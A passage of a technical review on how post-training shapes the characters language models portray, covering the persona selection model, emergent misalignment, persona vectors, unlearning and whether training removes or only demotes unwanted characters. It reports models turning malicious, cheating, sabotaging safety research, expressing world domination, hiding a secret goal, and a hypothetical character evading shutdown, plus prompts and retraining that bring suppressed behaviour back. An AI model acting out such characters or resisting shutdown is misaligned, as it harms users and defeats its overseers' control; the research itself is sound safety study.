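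Either way of counting becomes useless at the extreme. If the parts are tokens, nothing a model writes is ever new, because every model gives every token some probability. If whole responses are counted, almost every long response is new, because the model has never written that exact text before. Between these extremes, the answer depends on how one divides up the task. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the string functions were not new by either count. If handling nested functions is a further skill, the base model had a weak version of it and training strengthened it. If nesting is only an arrangement of the functions, training made the model produce arrangements that it had rarely or never completed before.

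A more informative test is to try the combination on problems that training did not reward. Yuan and colleagues' model could combine functions it had never practiced combining, and Park and colleagues' model used expression patterns missing from its training puzzles. A model that had only become more likely to repeat particular solutions could do neither. By this standard, reinforcement learning can teach a general way of combining skills, although *OMEGA* suggests that it seldom adds an idea missing from the practiced skills.

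The two counts are also useful for different purposes. Someone who samples a model's responses sees whole outputs, so a solution that goes from one in a million to one in three is new to them. A developer who wants to know what further training could produce can't rely on whole outputs alone, because the base model may never combine parts it already has. Testing the parts reveals some of these possible combinations, but Qu's two Qwen models could perform every step and still learned nothing from reinforcement learning until they were given worked examples of how the steps fit together.

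## Experiments on characters rather than problems

No program can identify which character a reply comes from as reliably as a program can check whether a solution is correct, so researchers who study characters rely on other language models as judges and on measurements of a model's internal activity. They study where a model's characters come from and how far training can change them.

### The persona selection model

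The most developed theory is the persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah set out for the AI company Anthropic in *The Persona Selection Model* (February 2026). They argue that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate the people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text, because predicting what they will say next requires some model of their beliefs and aims. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, whose replies the language model writes in a chat. In their view, the trained model is still simulating a character, and the Assistant's traits largely explain how the model behaves.

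The strictest version of this view treats training as conditioning, the statistical operation of updating probabilities on evidence. Each training example favors the characters that would have written that reply. If character i has weight w_i and gives reply y to prompt x with probability P_i(y | x), the example changes its weight to

w_i P_i(y | x) / Σ w_j P_j(y | x),

where the sum runs over all characters. Suppose the Assistant has a 0.1 percent chance of being a malicious programmer, a 10 percent chance of being a careless one and otherwise is a competent one. These three insert a security flaw with probability 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001. After one flawed program, the malicious character's weight rises to about 4 percent and the careless one's to 88 percent. After five, the malicious character has 97 percent, because it inserts flaws most consistently. Like the idealized reward update, this one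 can select characters but never create one.

Marks and colleagues consider the strict version somewhat too strong, but think it captures why narrow training can have broad effects. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code that nobody asked for also begin to express a wish to harm humans, a result researchers call emergent misalignment. Models fine-tuned to use archaic bird names begin to answer as if they lived in the 19th century, for example by giving the number of U.S. states as 38. Broad misalignment does not follow when the training prompts explicitly request insecure code. A helpful programmer would also write insecure code on request, so in the formula these examples no longer favor a malicious one.

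This theory is easy to fit to results after the fact. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so if the training had produced only a sloppy assistant, the theory could have explained that too. In the example above, one flawed program points to carelessness and five point to malice, but nobody has measured the corresponding probabilities in a real model. The experiment with explicit requests is better evidence, because nearly the same replies led to different characters when the prompts changed.

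Internal measurements also support the theory. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activity into many features, each active on only a small share of texts. Autoencoders trained on a pretrained model usually work well on its post-trained version, which suggests the two models represent similar concepts. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which under 1 percent of features were specific to the post-trained model, and say that such features often concern refusals, questions about the model's emotions or the chat format.

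An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows that post-training affects more than the Assistant's replies. They wrote the start of a user's message, in which a coin flip decides which of two tasks the user will give, and had the model continue it. One task was to calculate a probability with dice, and the other was to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the coin result that led to the dice problem 88 percent of the time and the other result 1 percent of the time. Over many such pairs of tasks, its pretrained version usually gave the two results about equal probability. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes, in which case training aimed at one character can also change how the model portrays others.

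### What larger-scale training might change

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior the theory explains. At one extreme, the network is a neutral simulator and all goal-directed behavior belongs to the characters it simulates. At the other, the network has its own goals and only plays the Assistant. An intermediate possibility is that training adds a simple mechanism for choosing which character to simulate.

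They illustrate this last case with two characters. Alice knows about events up to 2025, and Bob's knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to portray a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives the user although neither character lies, so an auditor looking for a deceptive character would find none. Training has added a new behavior, but all it changed is when each existing character appears.

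Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect post-training to reuse existing characters. First, post-training may teach a model little that is fundamentally new, which is the question behind the pass@k debate. They cite evidence for and against this. Models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, but small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seem to learn to solve them from scratch. Second, adapting a character is an easy way to fit post-training data, which consist almost entirely of conversations in which a helpful person could plausibly have written the replies.

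They expect the first reason to weaken as developers scale up post-training. The second might fail where no character offers a template, for example if a model learned to operate hundreds of factories directly. Their impression, which they did not measure, is that the theory predicted behavior no less well in 2025, even though post-training grew substantially that year. They still think it plausible that the theory will become much less useful.

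The main objection to extending the theory to heavy reinforcement learning is that a reward for results doesn't depend on whether a human-like character would have acted that way. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that networks starting from random weights can learn superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, with no characters to draw on. A language model starts from the Assistant, but strong reward pressure could gradually move it away from anything in its pretraining data. Marks and colleagues compare the reuse of characters to evolution's reuse of the same forelimb bones in different animals. Those bones became bat wings and whale flippers, so an Assistant adapted step by step could end up unlike any character the model learned in pretraining.

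Some problem-solving experiments make this more plausible. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model that learned merged steps absent from its pretraining data. But a shortcut for rewriting strings is far simpler than a set of aims, and no experiment described here shows reinforcement learning producing a character with no counterpart in pretraining. Marks and colleagues also leave open whether a model's written reasoning will stay readable under such training. They expect it to stay readable if the model treats it as the Assistant's thoughts, but not necessarily if the model treats it as a means of calculation.

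A different criticism is that post-training destroys the other characters. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) compares a language model to a market of traders who bet on what text comes next. Training takes money from the traders who predict badly, until only those who correspond to the Assistant have any left and the model can no longer generate other kinds of text. The essay connects this to "mode collapse", in which models become very bad at tasks such as creative writing.

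If wealth follows the conditioning formula, a trader can lose it very quickly. A trader who gives each training reply half the probability that the best trader gives it falls behind by a factor of two per reply, or about 8.6 billion after 33 replies. But traders lose money only on bets that training settles. A trader who predicts the Assistant's usual replies in ordinary chats and something else under unusual prompts keeps all their money if training never includes the unusual prompts.

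Current models seem closer to this second case. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it treated the request as part of a programming notebook and continued with the file's metadata, as a pretrained model might. The experiments on removing characters also show that instruction-tuned models readily play rude or sycophantic characters when prompted to.

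### Trait directions from pretraining to post-training

If post-training selects among existing characters, their traits should already be present in the pretrained model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from its training. The study examined 17 pretraining checkpoints and four traits: evil, sycophancy (agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong), impoliteness and humor.

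For each trait, they wrote prompts that bring it out and prompts that suppress it. Pretrained models don't reliably follow instructions, so the prompts describe a person called Alex, for example as someone who intends to cause harm, and then put him in a situation such as finding a neighbor's wallet. The model continues the text. A second language model scores each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers keep only those that pass both thresholds. They then average the network's activity at one layer over each kind of continuation. The trait direction is the difference between the two averages:

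v = h₊ − h₋,

where h₊ comes from the texts that show the trait and h₋ from those that show its opposite.

To steer a model, they add this direction to its activity h at the same layer while it writes:

h ← h + c m v/|v|,

where m is the typical size of the activity and c sets the strength. The steering effect is the average trait score with this addition minus the score without it, on prompts that don't mention the trait.

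Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, but the method needs coherent text, which the first checkpoints could not produce. The directions kept changing afterward. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, where 1 means the same direction and two random directions in such a large space would score close to 0. Adding directions from early pretraining to the fully post-trained model still made its replies show the corresponding traits. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found similar results with a second model, Apertus-8B.

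OLMo-3's post-training began with supervised fine-tuning, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO) and then RLVR. DPO uses pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the impolite trait, probably because its example replies are polite. The evil and sycophantic traits weakened mainly during DPO, and RLVR reduced them only slightly further. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets a persona and post-training "only tunes its volume". Because DPO had already weakened these traits before RLVR began, the experiment doesn't show what RLVR would do to them on its own.

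Steering shows that a direction from early pretraining can still make the post-trained model write evil or sycophantic text. It doesn't measure how often the model writes such text without steering. Steering might bring out a trait equally well before and after training, even if training had cut the trait's frequency from 1 in 100 replies to 1 in 10 million. A weaker steering effect after DPO is also ambiguous, because the model might resist steering more without showing the trait any less often in ordinary use.

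Moskvoretskii and colleagues also report a measure closer to ordinary sampling, the share of continuations that score at least 50 for a trait after a prompt that asks for it. This share did not track the steering effect, even within the same model. Directions from checkpoints that rarely expressed a trait could steer as strongly as those from later checkpoints.

### Narrow training that brings out a malicious character

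In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied how a malicious character emerges from training that never mentions one. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 requests and answers in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. When the answers were wrong, the model also began to give malicious replies to unrelated questions. For example, after training on bad advice about cars, when asked for quick ways to make money, it suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Fine-tuning on correct answers did not have this effect.

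Reinforcement learning produced the same result. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini using a second model that graded its answers and rewarded inaccurate ones. Each grade was a single number, so it gave o3-mini no malicious writing to copy. The researchers infer that general malice is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

The models' written reasoning supports this. The original o3-mini often mentioned that it was answering as ChatGPT, whereas the models rewarded for bad advice sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona", AntiGPT or DAN ("Do Anything Now", from a well-known prompt for getting around a chatbot's restrictions). The reward contained none of these names, so the models must have learned them earlier.

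Before the training, the character was mostly undetectable in ordinary replies. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o without safety training on 44 prompts designed to bring out misalignment. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 7 percent for misalignment, but the bad replies came from a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. The general malice that appeared after fine-tuning was not visible, although a test of this size could easily miss a character that appears once in many thousands of replies.

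The ingredients of the misaligned behavior were already present in the network. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data and found a feature they call the "toxic persona". Marks and colleagues note that it also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Adding this feature to the unmodified GPT-4o's activations made it give malicious replies, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations made them behave better.

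However, Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature by studying models that were already misaligned. They ranked the autoencoder's 2.1 million features by how much their activity rose after fine-tuning on bad advice, tested the top 1,000 by steering, and kept the 10 that best controlled misalignment. Before the fine-tuning, nobody would have known which features to examine. Once the feature was identified, researchers could sometimes use it to detect that a training procedure was producing misalignment before this was visible in the model's sampled replies.

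The starting model mattered more in reinforcement learning than in supervised training. Versions of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version when trained with the same kind of reward. Safety training made little difference in supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behavior has more influence when it learns from its own attempts. This matches the experiments on rare successes, in which reinforcement learning could strengthen only what the model sometimes produced.

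The change was also easy to reverse. After a model had become malicious from training on insecure code, fine-tuning it on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment on the test prompts. Since so few examples brought the ordinary Assistant back, the insecure-code training had probably not removed it. The same reasoning suggests that the harmless examples did not remove the malicious character either.

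Training a model to cheat can have a similar effect. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's short companion to the longer essay, reports that training Claude to cheat on programming tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. That desire did not appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for cheating. Anthropic uses the result as an illustration. It does not give the rate of such behavior before training or describe a search for matching features in the original model, so it remains unclear whether the character was detectable beforehand.

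This kind of cheating, called reward hacking, does not always bring out such a broad character. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with real programming tasks, reward hacking increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause general misalignment.

Two other results connect these characters more directly to pretraining. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared the features of four open-weight models before and after misalignment training. The training strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the characters people use to bypass a model's restrictions, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Adding single features to the aligned models produced misaligned replies up to 62 percent of the time. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents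 for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

To prove that a kind of document taught the model the character, researchers have to change the pretraining data, because a match between a feature and a document isn't enough. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining data made the post-trained assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better.

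### Role-play after training on mathematics

RLVR usually rewards correct answers and ignores the voice in which the model gives them. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, measured what this does to a model's ability to play assigned characters. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K with several methods. They then tested mathematical accuracy on MATH500 and role-play on PersonaGym, a benchmark that scores how consistently a model keeps to an assigned character:

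| Training | MATH500 accuracy (%) | Role-play consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.5 | 3.19 |
| Supervised, original solutions | 34.6 | 2.53 |
| Supervised, solutions rewritten in character | 37.4 | 3.31 |
| Distillation from Qwen3-32B | 45.8 | 3.12 |
| Distillation from Gemma3-27B | 45.3 | 3.06 |
| Distillation from Llama3.1-70B | 45.7 | 2.72 |
| RLVR | 46.8 | 3.06 |
| RLVR with characters in the prompts | 47.1 | 3.41 |

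Ordinary RLVR lowered the role-play score by 0.13, while supervised training on the original solutions lowered it by 0.66. Distillation's effect was either between these two or close to RLVR's, depending on the teacher. The scores have no error bars, so the small drop after RLVR may be noise. Training a model to imitate one style of solution seems to lower the score more than rewarding it for correct answers.

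The last method, which gives the paper its name, adds a randomly chosen character description to each training prompt and otherwise works like ordinary RLVR. It scored highest on role-play among the methods compared, even though the reward still depended only on the answer. None of the test characters appeared in training, so the high score did not come from memorizing them.

Oh and colleagues explain this with the idealized update from the beginning of this report, applied to styles instead of answers. Suppose that style s leads to a correct answer with probability u_s. Training multiplies the style's share of the model's replies by a factor proportional to

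1 + (exp(1/b) − 1) u_s,

where b is again the weight of the penalty for departing from the base model. With b = 0.2, a style that succeeds 80 percent of the time gains on one that succeeds 20 percent of the time by a factor of 3.9. Weakening the penalty further can never raise this factor above 4, the ratio of the two success rates. A style that never succeeds, by contrast, falls behind by a factor of 119, and by more and more as the penalty shrinks. Under this model, RLVR on a problem can drive out a way of speaking only if it practically never leads to the right answer, and it leaves the balance between two equally successful styles unchanged. Real training departs from this ideal, as the lost solutions in the pass@k studies show, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that style and reasoning are not so separate in practice.

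They also compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-32B, a larger model that had gone through RLVR. They told both models to solve MATH500 problems as a kindergartener. A judge found the Llama model's answers more childlike in 50 percent of pairs and the Qwen model's in 33 percent. The two models differ in much more than RLVR, so the controlled runs are better evidence of its effects.

### Attempts to remove a character

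Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, tried to remove characters from a model by changing its weights, so that it would no longer play them even when a prompt explicitly asked it to. They chose five characters (sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil) and paired each with a desirable counterpart, such as a respectful character for the impolite one. Each of the 50 test questions came with five differently worded instructions to play the unwanted character and five to play its counterpart.

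A judge scored how strongly each reply showed the unwanted character, from 0 to 4. The forgetting score is

25 × (4 − average score),

so 0 means that every reply shows the character at full strength and 100 means that no reply shows it at all. Before any unlearning, the impolite character had a forgetting score of only 3.7 in Llama-3.1-8B. Although post-training had made this model polite by default, it was rude in nearly every reply when the instructions asked for it. At least in this model, post-training had changed when the character appears without making it unavailable.

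In a short diagnostic test, Li and colleagues applied five existing unlearning methods to this character for 30 updates each. Every method either left the character active or badly damaged the model's replies. One method, NPO, made the model much less able to reproduce its old impolite replies, but the model produced other rude ones, and the forgetting score rose only from 5.3 to 8.5. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to give the old replies less probability, scored 73.7, but that score covers only the 19 of 250 replies that the judge could assess. Reply quality had fallen to 1.1 out of 100.

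Thirty updates may not be enough, and the results changed in longer runs with settings tuned for each method. NPO raised the forgetting score for the impolite character to 49 without damaging the replies. Gradient ascent no longer ruined the output, but it left the character as rude as before.

Li and colleagues' own method, PACE, did much better. It first finds a trait direction by comparing the network's activity across 400 pairs of replies. Each pair answers the same question, once as the unwanted character and once as its counterpart. Training then changes the weights so that a prompt asking for the unwanted character no longer moves the activity far along this direction. A second part of the objective keeps the rest of the activity close to what the counterpart's prompt produces, so the model has something sensible to write instead.

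On Llama-3.1-8B, PACE raised the forgetting score for the impolite character to 100 and reply quality from 74 to 93, but the model's average on four general benchmarks fell from 68.7 to 63.8. The forgetting score stayed at 100 when Li and colleagues translated the prompts into four other languages. Forgetting was less complete in other cases, with scores of only about 80 and 78 for the sycophantic character in two other models.

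Some characters partly returned under pressure. Li and colleagues had another language model write five successive prompts for each of 50 questions, each designed to bring the character out, and counted the reply that showed it most strongly:

| Character | Ordinary test prompts | Strongest of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 99.5 | 75.5 |
| Hallucinating | 90.5 | 70.5 |

Under the same attack, the impolite character stayed at 100, the apathetic one at 99 and the evil one at 91.5. This comparison resembles pass@5 because one success in five attempts is enough to count. On the ordinary test alone, the sycophantic character would have seemed almost gone.

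A high average score does not rule out a rare character. A score of 99 could mean that 4 replies in 100 show a faint trace of the trait, or that 1 reply in 100 shows it at full strength and the rest show none. These tests also vary only the prompts. Someone with access to the weights could train the model further, and Wang and colleagues' results show that a few hundred examples can quickly change which character a model portrays.

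None of these experiments measures how often a character appears by drawing thousands of ordinary samples from the same prompts before and after post-training, as Wu and colleagues did for solved problems. Li and colleagues score 250 replies per unwanted character, so even with a perfect score, the character could still appear in about 1.2 percent of replies on average. Larger samples would also require a more accurate judge. A judge that wrongly detects the character in 1 of every 1,000 harmless replies would raise about 10 false alarms in 10,000 replies, enough to obscure a character that appears only once.

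## Whether the results carry over from solutions to characters

Without counts of characters in large samples, any conclusion about how training affects rare characters relies on an analogy with solutions. By that analogy, reinforcement learning may be unable to remove a character if it only reweights what the base model can already do, and it may be able to create new characters if it can create new abilities.

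### The argument for demotion

The argument that training can only demote a character has three premises:

1. Reinforcement learning only reweights outputs that the base model can already produce.
2. The replies that portray a character are among those outputs.
3. Reweighting never lowers a probability to exactly zero.

It follows that a character the base model can portray survives any amount of reinforcement learning, however rare it becomes.

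Before the pass@k debate began, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, without relying on pass@k results. They prove, under certain assumptions, that if training weakens a behavior without eliminating it, some prompt can still bring it back. The essay *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, which doesn't rely on pass@k results either, accepts this argument for supervised fine-tuning but not for reinforcement learning. In its example, a model learns to predict three people, one of whom, Larry, is rude and impulsive. Fine-tuning on polite replies makes Larry less likely without necessarily erasing him, whereas strong reinforcement learning favors whatever earns reward, whether or not it resembles any of the three.

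The weakness of the three-premise argument is that "can produce" has two meanings. In the strict sense, a model can produce any text it gives a positive probability. In that sense, an untrained network that gives equal probability to each of 100,000 tokens can already portray a machine that resists shutdown, since it would write any particular 100-token reply once in 10^500 attempts on average. Even pretraining would only reweight its outputs. The argument is sound in this sense, but it applies to every kind of training and doesn't help predict what anyone will observe.

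In the practical sense, a model can produce an output if it appears within a feasible number of samples. The claim that reinforcement learning only reweights outputs the base model can already produce is then empirical. It fits most of the mathematics results but not the robot-factory programs or the merged steps, which appeared only after training. The claim that reweighting never reduces a probability to zero no longer supports the argument, because an output with a nonzero probability can still be too rare to observe. The argument seems to show more than it does because it uses the practical sense of "can produce" for the claim about reweighting and the strict sense for the claim about zero.

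The premise that base models can portray unwanted characters has better support. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips", a standard goal in stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. It more likely came from pretraining, and a short prompt could still elicit it after post-training.

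### How rare a penalized character becomes

Suppose the base model portrays a shutdown-resisting character in 10 percent of its replies to a prompt, and every such reply earns one unit of reward less than the others. At the KL-regularized optimum, the odds of the character shrink by a factor of exp(1/b), where b is the weight of the penalty for departing from the base model. With b = 0.1, the odds fall from 0.111 to 0.111 × exp(−10), or about 5 in a million. The number of samples needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing the character at least once is

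n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p),

which is about 600,000 for this value of p. The result depends heavily on the penalty weight:

| KL weight b | Character's share after training | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 200 |
| 0.2 | 0.07% | 4,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005% | 600,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.00000002% | 13 billion |

At b = 0.1, an evaluator who draws 1,000 replies has a 0.5 percent chance of seeing the character, but a service that generates 10 million such replies a day would produce about 50 examples daily. Neither the evaluator nor the service's operator could predict these figures from knowing only that the probability is above zero.

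If the character appears in 90 percent of the base model's replies to another prompt, the same penalty reduces that to about 1 reply in 2,400. But if training never penalizes the character on that prompt or similar ones, its share of those replies may hardly change.

Real training may also stop well short of the optimum, because GRPO can penalize only replies that it samples. If a resisting reply has a probability of 5 in a million, only about one in 25,000 groups of eight replies contains one. If nothing else affects the reward, the replies within every other group all get the same reward, so those groups contribute nothing to training. The direct pressure against a character therefore weakens as the character becomes rarer. Training on other prompts may lower its probability further or raise it again.

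### Answers that became unreachable

The studies behind the claim that reinforcement learning only reweights what the base model already does also contain evidence that outputs can disappear in practice. ProRL lost more problems than it gained, and 13 of its locked problems remained unsolved after 4,352 samples each. Wu and colleagues describe correct answers with very low probability as "effectively invisible under finite sampling". If training can make solutions disappear in practice, it can presumably do the same to replies that portray a character.

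Correct solutions to the locked problems disappeared during training even though they earned the full reward whenever they appeared. This strengthens the case that training can remove a character in practice. A developer who penalizes a character trains directly against it, so its probability might fall further than theirs did.

But the losses researchers have measured are small next to the one in the worked example, where the character becomes 20,000 times rarer. The base model solved one AIME problem in 14 of 128 attempts and ProRL solved it in none, which shows only that the success rate fell by a factor of about five or more. Even 16,384 samples, the most Wu and colleagues drew for any problem, could establish only a 550-fold drop from a starting rate of 10 percent.

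Losing a character would also take a much broader change than losing the answer to one problem. The model would have to stop portraying the character on almost every prompt that could bring it out. ProRL still solved 93 percent of the problems that its base model had solved, probably using many of the methods that the lost problems required. Yang found that models lost the ability to solve only 2 to 3 percent of problems after training. Even if training stopped a model from portraying a character in 97 percent of 1,000 different situations, the model would still portray it in the other 30.

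In the pass@k studies, the closest parallel to a lost character is the habit of writing code to solve problems, which some Qwen2.5-Math models lost, since that habit applied across many problems. But a prompt that explicitly asks for code might restore the habit, just as a prompt that describes a character might bring the character back.

### What a prompt can bring back

Wolf and colleagues calculate how long such a prompt needs to be. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture,

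P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one and α is the share of the bad component before any prompt. Text typical of P₋ is evidence for that component, so adding it to the prompt raises the component's share. If each sentence favors P₋ by at least β on average, measured as a log ratio of probabilities, a prompt of

(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences brings the model's expected behavior score within ε of the level that defines the bad component.

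Demotion lengthens this prompt only slightly, because the prompt's length grows with log(1/α). Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.000005 raises log(1/α) from 2.3 to 12.2. Wolf and colleagues estimate β = 20 for disagreeable behavior in Llama 2 13B chat, and at that value the required prompt grows by half a sentence.

Training may even shorten the prompt. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was five times as large in the chat model, which had gone through reinforcement learning on human preferences, as in the pretrained model. If training lowers α as before but raises β from 4 to 20, the required prompt shrinks from 2.1 sentences to 0.9 at ε = 0.01. The character would then be much rarer in ordinary use but easier to bring out deliberately. Wolf and colleagues offer this only as a conjecture.

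The theorem assumes that P₋ keeps behaving badly after every prompt and that the two components can always be distinguished. Nobody knows how to extract such components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used separately fine-tuned models as stand-ins. A training method could also change how the model responds to prompts for the character, as Li and colleagues' unlearning method did. The theorem is therefore evidence that low probability alone gives little protection, but weaker evidence that every character remains recoverable.

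Experiments with real models confirm that the prompt can hide or reveal a character. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that identified as Hitler after fine-tuning. They did so in 31 percent of cases without a system prompt (instructions placed before a conversation) and in 69 percent when the system prompt told them to be funny when role-playing. The rate fell to zero when the system prompt told them to adopt an unexpected character, so a tester who used only that prompt would have missed the Hitler character.

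The same problem affects inoculation prompting, a method that adds a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts and leaves it out afterwards. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), this reduced the behavior under neutral prompts, but two of the six models became more likely to follow instructions that asked for it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which harmless system prompts, or even prompts with the opposite meaning, brought the behavior back. In its own tests, the prompts that brought the behavior back most strongly also produced internal activity most like that from the training request. Evaluators could use this similarity to choose which prompts to test.

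### What further training can bring back

A suppressed behavior can also return when someone trains the model again. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, fine-tuned two models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint that points to a wrong answer. They then compared ways to train the cheating out. The cheating rate is the share of questions answered correctly without the hint on which the model switches to the hinted answer when it sees the hint. Accuracy is for questions with the hint, and both are percentages:

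| Training | GPT-OSS-20B, cheating | GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy | Qwen3-4B, cheating | Qwen3-4B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1 | 43.0 | 19.8 | 42.9 |
| Trained to cheat | 70.3 | 14.0 | 71.9 | 9.7 |
| Then supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 51.1 | 3.9 | 45.6 |
| Then gradient ascent | 44.7 | 31.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Then GRPO | 6.6 | 50.8 | 74.8 | 1.3 |
| Then PEARL | 2.0 | 55.4 | 1.6 | 48.1 |

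Several methods reduced cheating to well below its rate in the original models, so training can do more than undo what earlier training added. But a low cheating rate can be misleading. After gradient ascent, Qwen3-4B almost never cheated, but it also almost never answered a hinted question correctly.

GRPO alone did not suppress the cheating in Qwen3-4B. One likely reason is that the cheating model answered fewer than 10 percent of hinted questions correctly, so at least about two-thirds of groups of four attempts would contain no correct answer to reinforce. PEARL, a variant of GRPO by He and colleagues, addresses this by saving replies in which the model cheats and cutting them off at random points. The model then continues from the cutoff and earns a reward for recovering.

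He and colleagues next trained the models further, either on the original cheating data or on unrelated reasoning examples. In most settings, cheating returned least in the models trained with PEARL. The exception was Qwen3-4B, where supervised fine-tuning held up better against a large amount of cheating data. They ran similar tests on models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. Broad harmfulness is closer to a character than cheating is, and the models trained with PEARL resisted retraining much better than those trained with supervised fine-tuning or ordinary GRPO.

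These results show that two models with similarly low rates of a behavior can differ in how easily it returns, which pass@k would miss. They don't show that PEARL removed anything. A 2.0 percent cheating rate on GPT-OSS-20B is only two or three questions, and a test of this size couldn't detect much lower rates. Retraining on cheating data can also teach cheating from scratch, so its return doesn't prove that it had survived. A better test would compare how quickly cheating returns with how quickly a model that never cheated learns to do it.

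### The argument for addition

The opposite argument starts from tasks that the trained model solved but the base model never did. If these tasks show that reinforcement learning can create new abilities, perhaps it can create new characters too.

The easiest way for reinforcement learning to add new behavior would be to combine existing traits. Suppose the base model shows three traits independently, the first in 10 percent of replies and the other two in 1 percent each. All three appear together in 1 reply in 100,000, and 8,192 samples have an 8 percent chance of including such a reply. With b = 0.1, an extra unit of reward for the combination raises its share to 18 percent at the idealized optimum. This meets the definition of addition, although the base model already had every trait. As with solutions, whether the behavior is new depends on whether one considers the traits separately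 or together.

Real training would face the same problem as training on tasks with no initial successes, because GRPO can't reward a combination of traits that never appears in its samples. The robot-factory experiment overcame this with partial credit, which is easy to give for characters because a judge that scores traits on a scale gives some reward to a reply that shows only one or two of them. A developer could therefore train toward a new combination of traits in stages.

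Unwanted traits could also develop in stages. Suppose a model is rewarded only for finishing a task, and a shutdown sometimes interrupts it. Evading the shutdown could still earn the reward, but the model may never try this at first. It may sometimes succeed by asking for a delay or hurrying to finish, and training would reinforce these milder behaviors. They could then make outright evasion more likely to appear and be rewarded. This could happen without anyone rewarding resistance on purpose, though no experiment described above tested this sequence.

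But success on new tasks shows little about which aims a model has acquired. A model that learns to write robot-factory programs can use that skill for whatever goal the prompt supplies. If two aims lead to the same behavior throughout training, they earn the same reward, and the idealized update leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. To test for an aim, experimenters would have to change the situation so that the trained behavior no longer serves the supposed aim, and see whether the model finds another way to pursue it.

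An aim could also belong to the mechanism that selects characters, as the deception does in Marks and colleagues' example of Alice and Bob. In another of their examples, a model rewarded for keeping users engaged learns to portray whichever character each user finds most engaging, even if no character aims to keep users engaged.

*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* makes the stronger claim that the idea of selecting among human-like characters "completely breaks" under strong reinforcement learning. Its main evidence is that a model's written reasoning can become less readable and less faithful under such training. This is weak evidence for a new character. Abdulsalam and colleagues' model learned to compress several steps into one, which can make reasoning harder to follow without changing any aim. The essay also leaves open when selection would be replaced by something else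 and how to measure the change.

Supervised training is a more direct way to add a character, because the model doesn't have to produce the character first. Yue and colleagues found that distillation can give a student model reasoning patterns from its teacher, and the teacher's replies could also pass on a character. Even a description of the character may be enough. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

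*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) fine-tuned models on three profiles, each linking two behaviors, then prompted for one behavior without mentioning the other. The unmentioned behavior appeared in 45 to 56 percent of replies, depending on the profile, but in none of the 300 replies per profile from a control model without this fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had clearly added something, but perhaps only the link, since the control might also have shown the second behavior if a prompt had asked for it.

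### Why characters are harder to count

Even a small error rate in the judge can ruin a count of rare characters. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a character in 0.1 percent of the replies that don't show it. In 1,000 replies from a model that never portrays the character, the chance of at least one false report is

1 − 0.999^1000 = 0.63.

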